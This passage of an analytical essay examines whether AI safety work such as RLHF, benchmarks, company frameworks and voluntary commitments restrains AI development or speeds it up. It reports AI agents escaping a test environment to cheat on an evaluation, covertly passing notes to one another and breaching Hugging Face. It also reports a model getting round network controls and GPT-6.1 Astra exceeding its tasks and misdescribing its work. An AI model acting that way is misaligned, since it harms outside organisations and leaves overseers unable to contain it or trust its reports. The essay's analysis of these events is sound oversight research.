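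Christiano also rejected an early form of Wei Dai's worry about fixing visible faults. He expected companies to adopt RLHF once they ran into a fault it could fix, and he thought critics were too optimistic that shallow faults would force companies to find deep solutions.

He argued that the work was beneficial because researchers had to get simple methods working before they could make progress on harder ones such as debate, which has many of the same components. This half of his case is weaker. He conceded in the comments that most of the follow-up work did not succeed with GPT-3, and that debate needed models roughly 100 times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could have worked on something else in the meantime and let companies develop RLHF when they needed it.

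### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, he knew of no company focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system. He discounted Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

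Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success came mainly from being easy to use and free. People had not noticed how good language models had become, and he thought they would have noticed by GPT-4's release at the latest.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the $10 billion than it first seemed. In their exchange under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano accepted an increase of 2% to 5% on that basis. He thought it would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by one or two weeks. He estimated that the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra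 money would go more directly into building AGI and that ChatGPT might have changed the race a great deal.

Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies that RLHF sped up AI progress by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano later gave a much smaller estimate for his own work on RLHF and early language models, guessing that it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, or a few days in total.

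Christiano's and Habryka's estimates differ mainly because they disagree about what would have happened without the research. Christiano thought a team at OpenAI under John Schulman would have built a chatbot anyway, with supervised training on good conversations if necessary, and that the public would have reacted in much the same way. Habryka thought that chatbot would have been harder to control and would have said controversial things, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. He also thought that Schulman cared about safety and might have dropped RLHF if someone had convinced him that it was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

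Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, seemed to offer a test of how well a chatbot could do without RLHF. Habryka thought Microsoft had probably trained it with the best available alternative, and he called the result economically unviable. Another participant thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Habryka was also guessing about the training as an outsider. Microsoft released Sydney anyway, so its faults can't have been much of a barrier to launch, even if they hurt its commercial prospects.

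Another commenter guessed that RLHF is only slightly better than supervised training at producing good answers but much better at avoiding bad ones, which may explain part of the disagreement. Christiano had compared two OpenAI models, one trained to imitate the highest-rated answers and the other trained with RLHF, and saw a real but modest difference. Tests of average quality could easily miss the rare, appalling answers that stop a large company from launching.

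RLHF may have done more good than harm even if Habryka's figure is right. Suppose each extra month of preparation would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Eight weeks of acceleration would then add about 0.2 points, and RLHF would still be a net benefit if it otherwise lowered the risk by more than that. Losing a week also does less harm if few people would have used it to reduce the danger, which Christiano thought was true of 2018.

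Habryka was more worried about the number of companies in the race than about a release that came weeks earlier. He thought regulation would be much harder to pass with both Google and Microsoft investing heavily. Another participant replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

RLHF both raised some safety scores and made the model more useful, so people can mistake one kind of progress for the other. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues checked how often safety benchmarks, the standard tests of safe behaviour, mostly measure general ability.

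They gave 26 chat models ordinary tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. From the results they calculated the single capability score that best captured the differences between models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings match exactly, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. They treated anything below 40% as low.

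In this selection of their results, a higher benchmark score always means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
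| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| RMS calibration error | Being as accurate as its confidence suggests | 20.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

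MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena come closest to measuring what RLHF trains for, and scores on both tend to rise with capability, so a company could raise its "alignment" scores just by building a bigger model. The bottom rows show the opposite problem, that some dangers grow with ability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which might count as less safe than the far weaker GPT-2 because only GPT-5 could help design a weapon.

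These correlations don't show that safety research makes models more capable. Comparing the same model before and after safety training gives better evidence. In one such comparison, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant helps, but they warn that researchers tend to drop such controls once a benchmark becomes popular. They criticise Google DeepMind for citing a version of the bias test BBQ that mainly measures reading comprehension.

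Later studies partly support these findings. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and excluded eight that gave unreliable or uninformative rankings. Tests of ethics, bias and privacy were often more closely related to capability tests than to other tests of the same trait. In one question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

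In tests of refusal, by contrast, models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. This kind of safety therefore made models less helpful to users and was not just a by-product of ability.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues studied AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. More knowledgeable models were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60). In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. That correlation was −0.44 at first, across 21 models, but only −0.16 across 40, and the samples were too small to show whether the difference was real. Models with similar knowledge scores still differed in safety from one company to another, which fits the view that companies' training choices matter but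 doesn't show that those choices caused the differences. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' weaknesses substantially more than greater capability alone would predict.

### GPT-6 Astra

The launch of GPT-6 Astra raises the same questions, because OpenAI cited the model's better behaviour as a reason to delegate more to it. The follow-up studies suggest that greater capability alone doesn't explain such an improvement, so safety training may well have contributed. Checking this would require scores on OpenAI's internal test for many models of different abilities.

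It is also unclear whether the improvement brought Astra's launch forward, because that depends on whether OpenAI would have held back an Astra that behaved no better than Sol. OpenAI had already released Sol, which had a worse score, but it might have held back a more capable model that misbehaved as often. Its later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra makes that more plausible.

### What would settle the question

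An experiment could test Christiano's claim that supervised training was nearly as good as RLHF. Researchers would take a model about as strong as the one behind the first ChatGPT and train one version to imitate highly rated answers and another with RLHF. They would randomly assign users to one of the two in the same chat interface and measure RLHF's commercial value by comparing how many users came back or paid. Separate testers would try to provoke each version into bad answers, to see whether the supervised one was too embarrassing to launch.

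OpenAI's records from 2022 could show whether staff had tried a version of ChatGPT without RLHF, and whether managers would have released it. Google's and Microsoft's budgets from before and after the launch would help separate spending that ChatGPT caused from spending already planned.

Habryka said he would be more persuaded by evidence of RLHF teams at other companies with no close connection to Christiano's work. Dated project plans could show when such teams started. Christiano's estimate is probably about right if one of them was within a few months of a usable chatbot in November 2022, while Habryka's is more plausible if no such team had started by then.

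## Do safety frameworks and safety teams restrain companies or clear the way?

Christiano and Habryka had to guess what OpenAI's managers would have released in 2022 without RLHF, partly because the company had no published rule for such decisions. The leading developers have since published such rules in their safety frameworks. Defenders see a framework as a restraint, designed before anyone knows how much money it will cost the company. Critics think it clears the way for a release, because a company with a list of required safeguards knows exactly what it has to finish before a launch.

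### From a test result to a decision

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and other companies followed, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. OpenAI's version is called the Preparedness Framework. As OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains, a decision involves four steps:

1. **Choose the dangers.** OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. In 2025 it tracked three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.
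2. **Test the model.** Staff check whether its abilities reach either of two levels. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open up routes that never existed before.
3. **Build the safeguards.** A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A Critical model needs them during development too.
4. **Decide.** A committee of OpenAI's own safety leaders reads one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection, and then OpenAI's leadership decides.

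If a model could help an amateur hacker do what professionals can already do, and OpenAI rated it High, the company could train it to refuse such requests, watch for suspicious accounts, and release it. If the model could break into well-defended systems in ways no human team could, OpenAI might rate it Critical. The company would then also have to secure the computers on which its researchers were still training the model.

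OpenAI's framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. The people who decide whether that risk is acceptable are also responsible for the company's revenue, and they can change the rules. If a rival releases a risky system, OpenAI may relax its requirements, but only after it confirms that the risks have changed, announces the adjustment, and judges that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

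### How a limit can become a target

A safety framework restrains a company that would otherwise have released a model without safeguards, but clears the way for one that would otherwise have withheld the model. The two cases look the same from outside, because either way the company releases a model with safeguards.

A framework can also restrain companies and clear the way for them at the same time. Suppose one allows a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each unit of capability adds 0.1 percentage points. A company may then build up to 10 units. If safety research halves the danger per unit, the company may build up to 20, and the chance of catastrophe is still 1%. A company that uses its whole allowance therefore offsets the entire safety gain. Yet a company that would otherwise have run a 25% risk is far safer with the framework than without it. The framework does harm only if it leads a company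 that would have stopped earlier to go up to the limit.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers could raise the limits as they gained confidence in safety and alignment techniques, so progress on safety would allow them to build more powerful systems. But Altman and Brockman also argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what humans could understand.

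### Eight decisions from 2024 to 2026

The table lists disclosed decisions that followed a test result, an accident or a change in a company's own rules.

| Decision | Finding | What the rule required | What the company did | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | Medium risk on persuasion and on chemical and biological weapons | Medium or lower for release | Released it | Unchanged |
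| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Might help novices make biological weapons | Stronger protections; the 2023 policy also promised to define the next safety level first | Added the protections and released it, after dropping the promise | Limited |
| Anthropic's policy rewrite, February 2026 | No particular model | A pause in development without adequate safeguards | Dropped the pledge | Unchanged |
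| OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, July and August 2026 | AI agents escaped a test and attacked another company | Levels covered abilities, not accidents | Paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | Delayed |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Critical hacking ability | Safeguards during development as well as before release | Paused work on it, tightened security, and released a version that refuses advanced hacking | Delayed and limited |
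| OpenAI's training halt, September 2026 | A model got round network controls | Stop the affected activity unless staff could quickly rule out a real problem | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | Delayed |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Exceeded the scope of its tasks and sometimes misdescribed its work | No tracked ability covered this fault | Shelved the planned release | Stopped |
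| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No incident | Higher standards that Anthropic had just set itself | Delayed the first stage of training by at least six weeks | Delayed |

The first row shows how a framework can stop covering a danger. OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium on persuasion, but in 2025 it moved persuasion out of its framework and now relies on other policies, such as limits on using its tools for political campaigning. A later model could be far more persuasive without reaching any level in the framework.

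Claude Opus 4 was the first model to need the protections that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3. In 2023 the company had promised to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3, and Obsolete reported that it had not done so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy listed the abilities that would require Level 4. The current policy still lacked the detailed tests Anthropic had promised for detecting when a model was close to that level.

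Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety framework was a bigger retreat. That February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is strong evidence that a voluntary framework may not hold when following it would hurt the company. It is only weak evidence that safety research makes companies bolder, because the exception depends on the company's lead over competitors. It fits the defenders' view that competition would push companies ahead anyway.

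### The Hugging Face breach and the two Astra models

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, detected an intruder in its data-processing systems. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation. The agents had been passing notes to one another for months.

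OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then allowed them to resume case by case. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a suspicious action, and adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. No law required OpenAI to take on this substantial extra computing.

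On 7 August OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on Astra until it met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Astra's hacking ability looked as if it might be Critical, the only level at which OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development, so the pause followed the framework. OpenAI released the model in September with its more advanced hacking abilities blocked. Without the framework, it might have launched Astra sooner and with weaker protection. But the safety work also made the release possible, because OpenAI would have had to withhold Astra or break its own rule if it had lacked the safeguards.

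While the framework was holding Astra back, OpenAI was rewriting it, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The changes OpenAI has described since then are stricter. It says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its long-term aim is a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety-case rule lets a company continue only once it has evidence of safety, whereas a threshold rule lets it continue until a test finds danger. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft.

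On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration fault to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This went well beyond the rules OpenAI had described in August, which required staff to stop only the affected activity.

Eight days after that incident, news broke that OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributed the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. None of the three areas that OpenAI tracked in 2025 covers a model that does more than it was asked to. If GPT-6.1 was as good at hacking as Astra, the Critical requirements would have applied too, but the reported reason was its behaviour. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited GPT-6.1 as a model held back for safety and said that the company's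 new requirements slow its releases.

### Safeguards that companies switched off

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that companies often run their most powerful models internally without key safeguards. Chan said this may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, though Gioino notes that he didn't point to a particular one. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three organisations.

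Testing a model with its safeguards off makes sense, because testers can't measure how well it hacks if it refuses to. But OpenAI's rule for High models had to be met before deployment, and a test isn't a deployment. A company could therefore follow its framework and still expose outsiders to a model without safeguards.

This may be the clearest example of risk compensation on record. Companies switched off one protection while relying on another, the sealed test environment, which then failed. OpenAI has since concluded that it should not rely on sealed environments alone and now trains frontier models without live internet access. The danger also came directly from safety work, a test of the agents' hacking ability. Google and Meta disclosed similar incidents during cybersecurity tests. Public evaluations may be misleading for the same reason, and Chan suggested that they may not represent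 how companies have used the models.

### Safety teams and the people who left

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products.

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to a Hindi-language report by ETV Bharat (2026). In August the *Financial Times* reported that the company had also dissolved the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, and had moved its senior staff to other groups. OpenAI denied this. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson said the company still had research leaders for each of the three dangers it tracks,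 all reporting to its head of safety. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) also describes the closure as disputed. The *Financial Times* and OpenAI may disagree mainly about whether a team still exists once its members work in separate groups.

Spreading safety specialists across a company might help them notice problems early, or it might leave nobody with enough authority to oppose a launch. The closures count against one version of the critics' argument, Remmelt Ellen's view that safety jobs help companies look responsible, because a company that wanted its safety teams mainly for show would have little reason to keep closing them.

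Staff can also put pressure on a company by leaving. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the first stage of model training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that companies were racing towards AI that improves itself, and he reportedly gave up shares he had not yet fully earned, according to an opinion piece in the Financial Express. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team around the same time. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that Benton accused AI companies of underinvesting in safety and planned to evaluate AI from outside. Coxon's case shows that people outside safety teams are also willing to object. Neither departure shows whether safety teams had been restraining the companies.

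Anthropic has published a figure showing that about 6% of the computing power it uses for research and development recently went to safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. Gan's model of the AI race assumed that safety research got 5% of all computing power, including what serves customers. Anthropic's safety share of all its computing power would be below 6%, so his assumption does not look too pessimistic.

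### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The week Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face attack showed what badly aligned agents could do together. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

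Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that by 2026 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Christiano used a similar argument to defend his early work on RLHF. If they are right, safety research that sped up AI in 2018 did less harm than safety research that speeds it up now.

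The essay proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether it keeps its promises.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

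Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and some readers took the essay for marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, assess its models and safety practices. On 30 November, 11 days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional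 employees to safety and security work. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At double speed, 12 weeks of progress takes six, so even if the six-week delay had stopped all progress, it would have canceled only about the time saved on 12 weeks of progress. Progress continued during the delay because Anthropic delayed only one stage of training.

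The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the evaluators but thought their access fell short of what the companies had promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also thought a company could easily satisfy a legal duty to publish risk reports without being candid. Amodei promised to stop if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but thezvi found no explanation of how the company would realise this.

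Amodei, who heads Anthropic, bases his defence of the company on what he calls a race to the top, in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, almost always become more interested in the practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he concedes that this works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field, which is much of what the company's critics allege. He thinks the benefit outweighs the harm, but estimates neither.

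OpenAI published its proposal for capability limits within hours of Amodei's second essay. The company suggested measuring capability mainly by how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures. OpenAI wants common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind, and says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Its proposal left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

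### Which decisions count against the claim

Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence in the table against the idea that safety work makes companies reckless. Amodei says no accident prompted it, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him on the "costly delays". But Anthropic was also asking for laws that would bind its rivals, so it had something to gain from looking careful, and some of the security work protects its commercial secrets. OpenAI's 11-day halt is also good evidence, because it went further than the company's own rules required.

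Both sides can cite the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, because a known fault stopped the launch, but fixing that fault would presumably bring the launch forward. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4 support neither side until someone can show what the companies would have done without safeguards. The missing protections during tests support the critics, since developers apparently trusted their containment too much. The February rewrite shows how little a voluntary rule may bind a company, but it doesn't show that safety work makes risky development more acceptable.

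These eight cases are also a biased sample, because outsiders see only what companies disclose or journalists uncover. Suppose a company makes 100 decisions, slowing down in 10 and going ahead in 90. It announces eight of the slowdowns because they make it look careful, and outsiders learn of four of the decisions to go ahead because something went wrong. Slowdowns then make up two thirds of the visible decisions but only a tenth of all decisions. The bias can also hide restraint, since a company may quietly abandon a risky model before outsiders hear of it.

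All eight decisions come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies in May 2026, but Google disclosed it only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Embedded evaluators could make the record more reliable without revealing trade secrets by publishing how many models each company assessed, how many it delayed or changed, and how often executives overruled safety staff.

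## Did voluntary commitments take the place of binding law?

A company can rewrite its own safety framework without breaking any law, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Critics who want binding regulation suspect that voluntary commitments also give lawmakers a reason to legislate later or not at all. The rival view is that companies try out a practice, officials see that it is affordable, and a legislature then makes it compulsory.

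A legislature that writes companies' existing practices into law may act sooner than it otherwise would have, but also require less of them. Voluntary commitments could have delayed a law, weakened it, supplied its contents, or done several of these at once.

### How a promise can head off a law

The best experimental evidence comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how voters, government officials and activists (recruited with help from the conservation group Audubon) responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes reduced support for stricter government regulation in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

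Officials and activists also responded, which is important because they know more about the subject than voters and do more to decide which bills advance. But the experiments measured what people wanted after learning of a promise, and a bill can fail for many other reasons.

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found in two studies that when companies announced they were changing their practices, public support for a law requiring the change could instead increase, though the effect depended on people's politics. Besides reassuring people that a problem is under control, a company's promise can convince them that the problem is real.

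Companies can use such promises to prevent legislation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that restrain themselves just enough that campaigning for a law is no longer worth the effort. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a law would give the public 10 units of protection and campaigning for it would take effort worth 5 units. The public would gain 5 units overall, so it would campaign. If companies voluntarily provide 6 units, the law would add only 4, which is not worth the effort, so the public doesn't campaign. The companies then avoid providing the other 4 units.

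Everyone is better off in this example because nobody pays for a political fight. Maxwell and his coauthors identified conditions under which this is true in general. They also found that American companies cut their toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members, which fits the idea that companies restrain themselves when they fear a law.

The result depends on whether companies keep their word and on how hard it is to campaign. If companies deliver only 2 of the 6 units they promised, the public ends up worse off than if it had fought for the law. If an accident makes the news and the effort needed to win a law falls to 3 units, the 4 extra units are worth fighting for again, and the promise no longer prevents a campaign.

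*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, models regulation over time and finds that self-regulation saves the cost of administering a law but also leads to delay. When a regulator is ready to act, companies restrain themselves to prevent it from acting, which benefits them at the activists' expense. A delay of a few years may be tolerable for many kinds of pollution, but it is more serious for a technology whose dangers may grow quickly.

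### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised President Biden's White House that they would have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, protect the models from theft, and publish what the models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies joined in September. The companies said they intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

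About three months later, Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. This fits the template view, since the order made part of a voluntary promise binding.

According to the marketing-news site PPC Land, President Trump ended the duty by revoking the order on his first day in office in January 2025, then signed another in June 2026 that set up a voluntary review of new models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the government could spend up to 30 days examining a model for national security risks. The administration announced in August that it had finished the review framework, but it didn't publish it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and sent in edits.

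A voluntary scheme did replace a compulsory one here, but because of an election. The displacement view could explain this only if the 2023 promises had stopped Congress from passing a statute, which a new president could not have revoked alone. That is possible, but Congress had passed little technology regulation in the preceding years.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further than the White House signatories had. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level at which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level. Several companies missed the deadline and faced no penalty. California later made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers, but it did not require them to stop developing or deploying a model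 whose risks they couldn't keep below that level.

### California's veto and its second attempt

About three months after Seoul, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued those who didn't.

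Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings and imposed strict standards on even basic functions. He wanted rules based on better evidence about where AI was heading. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he didn't cite the companies' promises as a reason for waiting.

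Newsom did argue that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Critics make a similar argument about safety research. The argument applies to any incomplete protection, so accepting it every time would rule out nearly all safety legislation.

Companies influenced SB 1047 more through lobbying than through their voluntary commitments. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic wanted companies to design their own safety plans and face liability if the plans failed. This approach suited Anthropic because it had already written a plan, so its earlier commitment may have influenced the bill indirectly by giving it an alternative to propose.

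Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

SB 53 is the clearest case of a promise becoming a law. It also shows how modelling a law on a promise can weaken it, because SB 53 mostly requires companies to do what they have said they will do. A company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the law allowed it.

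SB 53 therefore came a year later than SB 1047 would have, and without its audits or general duty of care. The veto and the lobbying explain most of the delay and much of the weakening, while the companies' voluntary commitments explain what the law does contain. It is harder to say whether those commitments also made the narrower law look sufficient, though a legislator who knew that companies already published safety frameworks could reasonably see SB 53 as the easiest bill to pass.

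### Europe, New York and Illinois

The most open attempt to replace law with voluntary commitments came in November 2023, during negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules, at first without penalties. The three governments wanted to protect their own AI companies, including France's Mistral, and worried about falling behind the United States.

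They lost, and under the final Act developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but it still has to obey the Act. Under the code, companies adopt a safety and security framework much like those that companies had promised in Seoul.

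In Europe, promises probably supplied some of the detail without delaying or weakening the law. Negotiators agreed on binding duties first and let companies help write the code afterwards. That order seems to matter, because a company negotiating a code under an existing law is choosing how to comply, while one making a promise with no law behind it may be choosing whether to be regulated.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. New York's final version is therefore based indirectly on the companies' promises, which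 California had copied into its law. The more immediate causes of the weakening were industry lobbying and a wish to avoid two different sets of rules.

Illinois went further than California with SB 315, which requires safety audits. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), recent breaches by AI agents helped prompt the wave of state laws that includes SB 315. If companies' promises had satisfied state legislators, they would have had little reason to require outsiders to check them.

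Other states scaled back their AI laws for reasons unrelated to voluntary commitments. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reported that Utah's lawmakers rolled back parts of their 2024 disclosure law under pressure from Silicon Valley. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notifying people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The US Justice Department and xAI had sued over the original Act, but no court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

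### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. In one page, the signatories set out four layers of protection:

- **Internal controls** that monitor models during training and use, cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and prevent models from hacking.
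- **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and fixes them if they don't.
- **An independent external auditor** that assesses the controls and the monitoring.
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

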